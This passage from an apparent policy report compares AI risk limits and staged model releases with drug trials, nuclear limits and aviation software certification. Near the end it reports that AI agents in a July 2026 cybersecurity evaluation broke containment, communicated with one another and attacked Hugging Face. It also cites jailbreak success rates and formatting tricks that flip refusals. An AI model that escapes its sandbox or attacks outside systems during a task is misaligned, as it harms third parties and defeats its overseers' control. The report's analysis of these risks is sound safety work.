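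The companies also set no measurable targets for their safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Without such a target, an outsider can't do even the simple calculation about the 50 criminal groups.

SaferAI based its criteria on the method of Campos and colleagues, which its own staff had developed. A company that prefers another approach will therefore score badly even if it has good reasons. The researchers scored the text of the policies, so a clearly written but reckless limit could score well and a cautious company with a vague document could score badly. AI Lab Watch, another group, gave Meta 5% overall, while SaferAI gave it 21%. The scores for Anthropic also predate its 2026 policy. But the central finding doesn't depend on the scoring, because anyone can check whether a policy contains a probability.

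### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Many developers avoid stating a total by asking how much risk their model adds. This is often sensible. Blocking a model from explaining how to grow a common bacterium, for example, would frustrate students and barely hinder a terrorist, because microbiology textbooks already explain it. A developer also controls only its own models, so blaming it for cyberattacks that would have happened anyway seems unfair.

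Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk is usually the right measure for dangers that existed before AI, provided that companies state the increase in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Coronary heart disease kills roughly 9 million people a year, so a 5% rise would mean about 450,000 more deaths a year, compared with less than one for shark attacks.

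The estimated increase in risk depends heavily on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1 in 10,000 without AI, 4 in 10,000 with today's models and 5 in 10,000 after a new release. The new model adds 1 in 10,000 compared with today's models, but 4 in 10,000 compared with a world without AI.

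A baseline that moves with each release can hide a large rise in total risk. Suppose the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 a year and a rule lets each new model raise it by up to 10%. After 25 releases that each add the full 10%, the risk is almost 11 in 10,000 a year, even though every developer has followed the rule. The French railway rule avoids this because it requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. A new metro also usually replaces something, whereas a new AI model may add its risk to that of the models already in use.

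Competition makes the problem worse. If two companies are about to release equally dangerous models, each can argue that its own adds little risk because the other's will soon be available. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting rivals' expected models could lead every company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2025 revision lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

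Anthropic defends a similar position at more length. It argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. This could well be true when several rivals are only weeks behind. But the argument rests on a prediction by a company that benefits from going ahead, and it leaves out the chance that a pause would persuade others to slow down. Anthropic does commit to delaying development if it has a highly capable model, clearly leads its rivals and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment does not cover a close race, when the temptation to go ahead is greatest.

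Anthropic has also added checks for when it relies heavily on marginal risk. It must describe its competitors' models and safeguards, explain the benefits of continuing, and get approval from its board and from the trust that helps oversee the company. It has promised to disclose when a model poses a significant absolute risk. These checks make its reasoning visible, but they don't cap total risk.

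A fixed baseline would help, because future releases couldn't shift it. Anthropic already uses one in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where it measures a model's help against what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. Marginal risk is probably most defensible as a way to decide which safeguards are worth having, with a separate limit on total risk to decide whether the industry can go ahead at all.

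OpenAI has proposed limits that would apply to every developer. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before exceeding each successive limit on capability. This would weaken the excuse that a rival will go ahead anyway. But OpenAI has not set the first threshold, and one of its suggested measures is how well a model predicts text, which is an even less direct measure of harm than a hacking test.

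### Illustration: dividing one limit among developers

A government that limits the total risk from frontier AI has to translate that into a limit for each company. Suppose it decides that the chance of an AI-assisted event that kills at least 1,000 people must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. There are five frontier developers, and experts have identified four ways such an event could happen: a biological attack, a chemical attack, a cyberattack on infrastructure and an AI system acting outside human control.

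If the government divides the limit equally into 5 × 4 = 20 shares, each developer may add a risk of 1/10,000 ÷ 20, or 5 in a million a year, through each scenario. This is equivalent to one event in 200,000 years. A developer with ten models in service would have to keep the average risk per model below 1 in 2 million a year for each scenario.

Adding the chances of separate events is cautious in one respect, because the chance that at least one will happen can't exceed the sum, even if the events have a common cause, such as a jailbreak that works on every company's model. But the sum covers only the events on the list. A fifth scenario that nobody thought of has no share of the limit, and neither does an attack that needs two companies' models together, unless someone decides which company it counts against.

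Equal shares also raise questions of fairness. If a sixth company enters the market, the government must cut everyone's share to about 4 in a million or let the total rise by a fifth. A developer with a billion users also gets the same allowance as one with a million. Dividing the total by use would suit the larger company better, but it would let developers impose more risk as they grew.

A regulator could let companies decide more of how the risk is divided. American rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits for falling debris, toxic gas and blast waves. In 2016 the FAA replaced them with one limit on the combined risk, so an operator with little toxic fuel could accept somewhat more risk from debris. An AI regulator could give each developer a combined limit of 20 in a million a year to divide among the four scenarios. The regulator would then have less control over the worst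 scenarios, such as a biological attack, which could kill far more people than a chemical one.

Severity matters as much as the division. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people causes 0.1 expected deaths a year. If it would kill 10 million, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. A single probability limit for all events that kill 1,000 or more people would allow both the same probability, so a government would need at least one stricter limit for the larger event.

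### Illustration: a 1% chance of killing everyone

Some of the risks that developers describe would affect all of humanity. If AI had a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying from it would be 1 in 100. That is 100 times the British limit for members of the public, which is 1 in 10,000, and ten times the limit for workers in dangerous jobs, who are at least paid for the work.

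Large benefits would be unlikely to outweigh a risk of that size. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, a 1% annual chance of losing everyone amounts to 82 million expected deaths a year. Even if AI prevented all of the roughly 62 million deaths that now occur each year, it would cause more expected deaths than it prevented. This comparison leaves out other benefits, such as less poverty, and counts the death of a child the same as the death of a 95-year-old. Correcting for age would generally make the risk look worse, since extinction would kill people of all ages.

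Cutting the chance of extinction to 1 in 10,000 a year would bring each person's risk down to the British maximum, but the expected toll would still be 820,000 deaths a year, and the chance over a century would be about 1%. British regulators designed their limit for someone living near an industrial site, in a country that would survive an accident there. The limit doesn't account for the people who would never be born, or the loss of everyone who could rebuild.

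The limit could also be based on the natural risk of extinction. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used how long humans have existed to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. They concluded that it is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, and probably below 1 in 87,000. Limiting the risk added by AI to a tenth of the lower figure would mean a limit of about 1 in 870,000 a year. The choice of a tenth would be as arbitrary as the NRC's 0.1%, but the result shows that a 1% risk is far above anything established methods would allow.

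### Whether to name a number

Critics of numerical limits have a good case. A government that publishes a limit of 5 in a million implies that somebody can tell that risk from 50 in a million, but nobody can do this for an AI-assisted biological attack. If plausible estimates run from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, a developer can choose assumptions that put its model below the limit. The NRC had far better data on reactors, but decided in 1990 not to make its risk benchmarks a condition of a licence.

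A company that doesn't name a number is still deciding how much risk to accept. If it says only that it has "sufficiently minimised" the risk, the public can't tell whether that means a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The company can also accept more risk the next year without changing the policy's wording.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the limit on risk with the estimate of it. People can decide how much risk they will accept even when the evidence is too weak to narrow the estimate beyond a wide range. For example, a parent can decide that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a child drowning is too high without knowing how dangerous a particular river is. The objection of false precision therefore applies mainly to confident estimates, and much less to a published limit.

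The FDA's rule for diabetes drugs suggests a way to apply a firm limit to an uncertain estimate. The agency compared its limit with the upper end of the plausible range of risk, so companies with weak evidence found it harder to pass. An AI developer whose range ran from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 would have to treat the risk as 1 in 1,000. If that exceeded the limit, the developer could gather better evidence, strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back. The rule would be strict where evidence is scarce, and companies would complain that they could never meet it for the rarest disasters. They could also dispute where the plausible range ends, because that range has no statistical definition when the estimates come from expert opinion.

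Ziosi and colleagues mention robust decision-making, which planners use for climate risks, as another approach when nobody trusts the probabilities. Analysts test each option against many possible futures and look for one that performs tolerably in most of them. A developer might find that limiting a model to vetted users works reasonably well whether attackers are clumsy or skilled, while open release works only if they are clumsy. The method can rank the options without a single estimate of risk, but someone still has to decide what counts as tolerable.

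Safety cases also require someone to choose a limit. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Such a document has to argue that the risk is low enough, and a reviewer can't check the argument without knowing what level of risk counts as low enough.

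On balance, governments and developers should publish numerical limits for the worst outcomes, rounded to the nearest factor of ten, and give their risk estimates as ranges. Capability thresholds would still guide most decisions, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. For harms such as manipulation, where people disagree even on the unit of measurement, a written standard and an independent judge are probably better than a made-up percentage. A published limit of 1 in 10,000 might be too lax or too strict, but people could debate it before the next release.

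## Limiting the first exposure when effects are unknown

A limit on harm is hard to apply to a product that nobody has used yet. Before a new drug is first tested in people, the developer has only laboratory and animal results, which are sometimes badly wrong about its effects in humans. Doctors therefore give a small dose to very few people, wait, and raise the dose only if nothing serious has happened. AI companies have begun to release some of their most capable models in stages for a similar reason, but they have no shared rules for moving from one stage to the next.

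### Calculating the first dose

The standard American method for setting a drug's first dose in healthy volunteers comes from FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005). Researchers find the highest dose that causes no significant increase in harm compared with untreated animals. They usually convert this to a human dose by body surface area instead of weight, which gives a lower and safer figure. To do so, they divide the dose in milligrams per kilogram by 6.2 for rats, 3.1 for most monkeys and 1.8 for dogs. They then take the lowest result, unless they know that one species is a better guide to humans, and divide it by a safety factor, normally 10.

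Suppose a drug does no harm to rats at 31 mg/kg or to dogs at 18 mg/kg. The rat figure converts to a human dose of 5 mg/kg and the dog figure to 10 mg/kg. Researchers take the lower one and divide by ten, which gives 0.5 mg/kg, or 30 mg for a 60 kg person.

The safety factor allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and for harms that animals can't report, such as headaches. The factor of 10 is a convention, which the FDA calls "historically accepted". Researchers should raise it if the harm in animals was irreversible, came without warning or increased steeply with the dose, or if the drug acts on a part of the body that no earlier drug has targeted. How far to raise it is largely a matter of judgement.

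Researchers can also start from the lowest dose they expect to have any biological effect in humans, known as the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL). They estimate it partly from experiments on human cells. The first volunteer then gets a dose that should barely do anything, rather than a fraction of the highest dose that seems safe, as in the FDA's method. Either method is probably safe enough for most drugs, but in the 2006 trial their starting doses differed by a factor of 100.

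### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulated immune cells called T cells. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped to treat autoimmune diseases and a type of blood cancer with it. On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial, at a private unit on the site of Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six received the drug and two received a placebo, with ten minutes between infusions.

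*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that severe headaches began about an hour after the six volunteers' infusions, followed by fever and falling blood pressure. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damage to their lungs and kidneys. All survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

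TeGenero chose a starting dose well below the limit given by the usual method. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg, which converts to about 16 mg/kg in humans, so a tenfold safety factor would have allowed 1.6 mg/kg. The company gave 0.1 mg/kg. But Sims estimates in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)* that this dose was enough to occupy about 90% of the drug's targets on the volunteers' T cells. Sims considers occupancy below 10% more suitable for a drug that stimulates the immune system, which would have meant starting at 0.001 mg/kg. Sims made this calculation after the accident, when it was clear which data mattered.

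The wide margin failed because monkeys didn't predict how people would react to the drug. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of dose prediction, attributes the difference to the drug's target, which is present on a type of T cell in humans but not on the same type in monkeys. Dividing the dose by 10 or even 160 allows for people being somewhat more sensitive than animals, but it doesn't reliably protect them from a reaction that the animals can't have.

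According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the sixth man received the drug at 9 a.m., an hour after the first. Attarwala (2010) reports in *TGN1412* that the first man was already showing symptoms by then. If the staff had treated one man and waited until the afternoon, probably only he would have been injured, instead of all six.

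An immunologist's letter to the ethics committee had raised the possibility of this reaction, a flood of immune signalling chemicals, but called the risk low. Neither the committee nor the regulator's medical assessor questioned the short intervals between the men's doses. The trial unit sent its blood samples to an outside laboratory, so the doctors did not have the results while the men were deteriorating.

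### What regulators changed

A British expert group led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). One was that similar trials should give the first dose to one person, then wait long enough for a reaction to develop before treating anyone else (Pharmafile, *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*).

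The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline in 2007 and extended it in 2017, after a 2016 trial in Rennes, France, in which one volunteer died and several others fell seriously ill. Dozens of people had already taken lower doses in that trial without serious harm, so a safe first dose had not been enough. Under the extended *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, researchers normally treat one person first at every new dose and review the results before treating the rest of the group. They must also decide in advance how fast the dose can rise, the maximum exposure for any participant, and which reactions will stop the trial. The guideline does not require MABEL, and researchers choose between the methods according to how uncertain they are about the drug and how well the animals represent people.

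None of this sets an acceptable chance of injury. The Royal Statistical Society called for public debate about the maximum risk that healthy volunteers should face, but regulators have mostly managed without setting one by keeping the number of people who could be hurt very small.

Small trials are much worse at detecting delayed harm than immediate harm. In a 1993 trial, the hepatitis B drug fialuridine caused liver failure that killed five patients and left two others needing transplants. Attarwala notes that an earlier study of 43 patients, treated for two or four weeks, had shown no sign of liver damage at first. In the 1993 trial, the first patient fell ill in the 13th week. The doctors stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients then developed severe liver damage, which waiting a few hours between patients would not have prevented.

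### Raising the dose step by step

After the first dose, researchers need a rule for increasing the dose. Cancer trials often use the "3+3" design, which relies on counting dose-limiting toxicities, side effects severe enough to prevent a further increase. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2016) describes this design and its main alternatives.

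1. Three patients receive a dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients get a higher dose.
2. If one of the three has a toxicity, three more patients get the same dose. The trial moves up only if all three of the new patients avoid one.
3. If two or more patients at the same dose have a toxicity, the trial stops going up. Researchers usually treat the dose below as the highest that patients can tolerate.

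Let p be the true chance that a patient has a dose-limiting toxicity at the current dose. The chance that all of the first three avoid it is (1 − p)³. The chance that exactly one of them has it and the next three all avoid it is 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³. Adding these gives the chance that the trial moves to the next dose:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

| True rate of dose-limiting toxicity | Chance of moving to a higher dose |
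|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 33% | 43% |
| 50% | 17% |

Even when a dose causes severe side effects in half of all patients, the trial has about a one in six chance of giving the next group a higher dose. The chance of this happening at two such doses in a row is only about 3%, so a trial rarely goes far beyond a very toxic dose. The rule also stops about one trial in 11 too early when the toxicity rate is 10%, which many cancer doctors would accept.

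The design implies a high tolerance for harm. Researchers usually look for the dose at which 20–33% of patients have a dose-limiting toxicity, according to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*. Many of these patients have cancers that no longer respond to standard treatment, and with traditional chemotherapy a stronger dose was generally expected to work better. The European Medicines Agency considers it inappropriate to look for the maximum tolerated dose in healthy volunteers, who get no medical benefit in return for the side effects.

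Unlike the 3+3 rule, model-based designs let researchers choose the rate of toxicity they are aiming for. In the continual reassessment method, they pick a target, say 25%, and use a curve that relates dose to toxicity. They update the curve after each patient and normally give the next patient the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target, without skipping untested doses. A related design, escalation with overdose control, caps the probability that a patient gets too high a dose. In simulations by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, such designs treated more patients at the right dose than most of the simple rules.

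Doctors have been slow to adopt model-based trial designs. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* found that 74% of cancer trials in its 2020–2022 sample still used the older 3+3 rule, down from 88% in an earlier review. Yet *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) reports that model-based designs make up more than 60% of the new designs that statisticians publish. Doctors can apply 3+3 without a statistician, which seems to matter more to them than accuracy. People who apply release rules for AI will probably also prefer simple rules to more accurate ones.

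Many newer cancer drugs don't work better at the highest tolerable dose than at lower doses, so in 2021 the FDA began Project Optimus, which encourages companies to compare several doses and to count milder and later side effects.

### Releasing an AI model in stages

An AI developer can limit exposure by limiting who uses a model and what they can do with it.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls |
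|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees, and AI agents working for the company | Nearly everything, if the containment works |
| Selected users | Vetted companies or researchers | Who has access and for what purpose |
| Capped access | A larger group, or the public within limits | Number of requests, connected tools and blocked topics |
| General release | Anyone who signs up | Safeguards, monitoring and withdrawal |
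| Published weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Almost nothing |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* uses similar categories. It comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. It advises developers to return to the guidance at each stage of a phased release, and to repeat their checks when an update significantly expands what a model can do. Similarly, a drug company can't change a molecule and rely on the old trials.

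OpenAI tried something close to dose escalation in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Each version was more capable than the last, and the company had months between releases to watch for trouble. But because it published the weights each time, it could have held back the larger versions but could not have withdrawn one it had already released.

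Anthropic released its Claude Mythos models more cautiously in 2026. In April, citing a leap in hacking ability, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards on Claude Fable 5 sent some requests to a weaker model.

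This order made sense because the first users were people who could reduce the danger to everyone else. A company that finds a flaw in its software in April can repair it before criminals get a similar tool in June. It is less clear how much the head start helped. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain.

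Anthropic also couldn't learn from the restricted release what criminals would do with the model, because it had picked organisations it trusted. Drug developers face a milder version of this problem, since healthy volunteers may not react as sick patients do, and they solve it by enrolling patients in the next phase. An AI company can't enrol criminals, and although it can pay experts to imitate them, it learns how real criminals use the model only when it widens access.

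### Proposals for AI trial phases

Several proposals would make these stages more like clinical trials. In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, a physician who has worked on trials argues that developers should narrow a model's permitted uses until they can test each one properly, and test again when the use or the model changes. Companies with specially certified security could act as trial sites, testing a model under controlled conditions before its public release. The essay's table pairs public chatbot betas with phase 4, the studies done after a drug is approved, and lists no standard AI counterpart to study sites.

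Narrowing a general-purpose model's uses would make testing far easier, but it would remove much of the model's value. This approach suits hospitals better, because a hospital usually wants AI for a particular job. In a 2025 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, Jacqueline You and colleagues proposed four phases for hospital AI, covering safety, efficacy, effectiveness and monitoring. In the first phase, a tool can run in "silent mode", where it receives real patients' data but its output doesn't affect their care. If the tool recommends sending home a patient who is having a heart attack, the researchers find out about the error without it harming the patient.

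A developer could test an agent in a similar way by recording the actions it chooses without carrying them out. This would work for a single decision, such as whether to approve a refund, but less well for long tasks, because later actions depend on the results of earlier ones.

Another 2025 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, by Jacob Rosenthal, Ashley Beecy and Mert Sabuncu, questions whether fixed phases suit medical language models. Developers usually train a model, freeze it, test it and then put it into service. But a language model in a hospital may be updated or learn from feedback, and doctors change how they use it as they get to know it. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore propose "dynamic deployment", in which researchers continuously monitor the whole system in service, including its users and their working routines, and use the results to adjust it. The idea draws on adaptive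 trials, such as the simple 3+3 design, where researchers change the treatment according to rules they set in advance.

With one-off approval, the approved version may soon be out of date. Dynamic deployment addresses this weakness but makes the evidence harder to interpret. If a hospital changes its system every month, good results in March may not be good evidence about the version in use in June. The method would need a cap on the number of patients affected by each change, and a quick way to restore the previous version. A hospital can arrange both. It also has doctors to check the system's advice, and it keeps records of what happened to each patient, whereas the developer of a public chatbot usually has no such records.

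### Where the comparison with a dose fails

A model's capability can't be halved like a drug dose, because it has no single scale and varies with the prompt and the connected tools. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, used a rough equivalent of a dose. It required new tests each time "effective compute", a measure of training calculations adjusted for better methods, grew fourfold. That gives a developer regular points at which to pause and check the model, but equal steps in compute need not produce equal steps in danger. Several of the FDA's reasons for a larger safety factor, including novelty, irreversible harm and a lack of warning signs, would apply to a new frontier model, but there is no agreed quantity to divide by such a factor.

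A small group of users can still cause a lot of harm. A drug trial with 20 volunteers can seriously injure about 20 people at most, but one user of a sufficiently capable model could help to injure thousands. Limiting access to 20 users therefore makes a disaster less likely without making it smaller. The 3+3 rule would be nearly useless against such an event, because it is designed to detect side effects that happen to a fifth or a third of patients. If one deployment in 100 led to a catastrophe, the rule would still allow wider access 99.9% of the time.

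Harm from an AI model may also appear too late for a waiting period to catch it. The danger of TGN1412 became clear in about an hour and that of fialuridine in about three months, but a criminal who learns something from a model today might use it years later, and no developer will wait that long between stages.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer limit who uses the model, because it can't recall the copies. Theft could have much the same result, so restricting a model to a company's own staff works only to the extent that the computers storing it are secure. Developers of the most capable models should therefore publish the weights last, if at all, after a long period in which they could still have withdrawn the model.

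Testing an AI system can hurt people who have nothing to do with the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which, unlike the TGN1412 volunteers, had not agreed to take part in an experiment. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

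Developers therefore need to treat the evaluation as the first exposure. They could borrow the rule of treating one volunteer first, by running a single agent in a sealed environment and reviewing what it did before starting any more. A single-agent run would not have revealed how hundreds of agents behave together, just as a safe first dose in Rennes did not show what a higher one would do. Developers would also have to increase the number of agents in steps, review the results after each step, and allow no connection to outside systems until they had tested the containment.

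## Gathering enough evidence that the limit is met

Starting with a few users reduces the damage if a product turns out to be dangerous, but a clean record among them is weak evidence about rare harms. Developers need more testing to support a stricter limit. A few hundred clean tests can support a limit of one serious harm in 100 uses, while a limit of one in a billion hours would take about 340,000 years of testing.

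### The rule of three

Suppose each test has the same chance p of causing harm, and the tests are independent. The chance that n tests in a row cause no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound, statisticians find the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

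p ≈ 3/n

After 300 harmless tests, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1 in 100.

| Limit | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would still need 1,000 years to reach the last figure. One failure during testing raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the tester needs nearly 60% more tests. Requiring 99% confidence, with no failures, raises the 3 to 4.6.

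Drug-safety staff use the same rule when a trial shows no cases of a reaction they are worried about. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule also works for subgroups. If a trial of 3,000 patients includes 150 people over 75, finding no cases puts an upper bound on the risk of 1 in 1,000 for patients as a whole, but 1 in 50 for those over 75. The true risk may be far lower or even zero.

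### What drug trials can detect

The usual minimum for a drug's safety data comes from E1, a 1994 guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. For drugs used long-term against conditions that don't threaten life, it says about 1,500 people should have taken the drug in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. E1 notes that if none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the true one-year rate is probably no more than 3%, by the rule of three.

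With 1,500 patients, the chance of seeing a reaction even once falls quickly as the reaction gets rarer.

| True rate of the reaction | Chance of at least one case in 1,500 patients |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5% |

A single case may not be enough to raise suspicion either, especially if people get the same illness without the drug. Makers of rotavirus vaccines had this problem. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea, and around 2000 it was killing more than 400,000 young children a year. RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine sold in the US, went on the market in 1998. In the trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants. Intussusception is a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into the next. The difference between the two groups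 was so small that it could easily have been due to chance.

Doctors reported more cases of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, once the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield was in wide use. US health officials suspended the vaccine in July 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later estimates put the risk at about 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants.

By the rule of three, 30,000 vaccinated infants without a case would rule out a risk of that size. But roughly 1 infant in 2,000 has intussusception in the first year anyway, so researchers could not expect zero cases in a large trial. The makers of the next two vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, had to compare large vaccinated and placebo groups. The RotaTeq trial enrolled 68,038 infants and the Rotarix trial 63,225, with about half in each receiving a placebo. Both were published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006. In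 the weeks after a dose, there were six cases with RotaTeq and five with its placebo, and six cases with Rotarix and seven with its placebo.

Even these trials could not show that the risk was zero. Monitoring after approval found that both vaccines probably cause a case in between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 vaccinated American infants. Doctors still recommend them because they prevent far more cases of serious illness than they cause.

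The extra evidence also took time to gather. More than six years passed between RotaShield's withdrawal and RotaTeq's approval in the US. In the poorest countries, where rotavirus killed a few children in every thousand, even a vaccine with RotaShield's risk would probably have prevented many more deaths than it caused. Demanding stronger evidence can therefore cause harm too, and AI developers can fairly make this argument if their product has comparable benefits.

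### Why testing alone cannot certify critical software

Software flaws are present from the start, unlike wear in an engine, and each one causes a failure when a particular input triggers it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter per hour than the FAA's. If the software exactly met that limit, a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

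One shortcut they considered was to extrapolate from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs. In an earlier experiment, the chance that a program would fail on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the limit after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because that bug would almost never cause a failure.

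Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the software and let them vote. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 inputs, and fail independently, all three will fail together only once in a billion inputs. Butler and Finelli objected that confirming independence would take the same impossible amount of testing. Programmers who work separately can still mishandle the same difficult input, and John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already found evidence against independence in a 1986 experiment. When they ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases, the versions failed together much more often than chance would predict.

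Butler and Finelli did find one case in which testing works. If a system receives only one input a month, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard would take 16 days. A chatbot is closer to this than a flight computer is, because its developer can run thousands of conversations at once. A large AI company could easily run three million short conversations. Deciding whether each answer was harmful is harder, as the NOHARM team found with only 100 medical cases.

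The statistician Bev Littlewood came to a similar view of testing, writing in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

### How aviation certifies software instead

Since nobody can test software for 340,000 years, regulators look at how the manufacturer built it. The main standard, DO-178C (2011), sorts software into five levels, from A, for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. The manufacturer must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. For many level A objectives, someone other than the software's author must do the checking.

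Level A also requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software may deploy reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Testers need one test in which both conditions are true and two in which only one is true, a different one each time. For a decision with ten conditions, this can take as few as 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every possible combination.

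None of this produces a failure rate. According to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data because their results did not deserve confidence. Manufacturers also add redundancy. The Airbus A320, for example, has two kinds of flight-control computer with different hardware and software, so that one flaw is less likely to disable both.

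The standard has a very good record. *Bounding the Black Box* repeats a claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software developed under it. That claim depends on what counts as a software failure. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX largely did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe. A careful development process can show that software meets its requirements without showing that those requirements are safe.

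Machine learning fits the standard badly. In a neural network that recognises runways, no line of code corresponds to the requirement "recognise a runway", because the behaviour comes from weights learned from data. Researchers can sometimes prove mathematically that a network will behave correctly, and have done so for a collision-avoidance network of about 300 neurons, but the method becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons.

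The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore been developing separate guidance. Its 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist or work alongside a person, but excludes those that keep learning in service. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training and test data cover those conditions, and monitor for inputs outside them. EASA opened consultation on its first detailed regulatory proposals in November 2025. A joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has drafted an industry process standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. The FAA's 2024 roadmap also separates AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn.

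A neural network that detects runways can meet such requirements because engineers can describe the weather, light and camera angles it will encounter. The developer of a frontier model would fail at the first step, because it can't list the conditions in which people will use the model.

### Why a clean AI test proves less than it seems to

The rule of three applies only if the tests are independent, resemble real use and reveal every harm, and if the product does not change after testing. Each of these assumptions can fail for frontier models.

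Test prompts often differ from what users type. Suppose a developer runs 3 million conversations without a serious harm, but none of them is about combining medicines. If such questions make up 1% of real use and the model gives dangerous advice in 1 in 1,000 of them, the overall rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit of 1 in a million that the developer believes it has met. Even minor changes in formatting made leading language models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time, according to research cited in *Bounding the Black Box*.

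Attackers look for the prompts that a random sample would miss. The security company Gray Swan pays people to try to break AI models' safeguards and publishes the results. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model succeeded in its November 2026 competition, compared with 11.4% against the weakest. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, an attacker with a 0.3% chance per attempt would have about a 95% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts. Once a prompt works, the attacker can also reuse it or share it.

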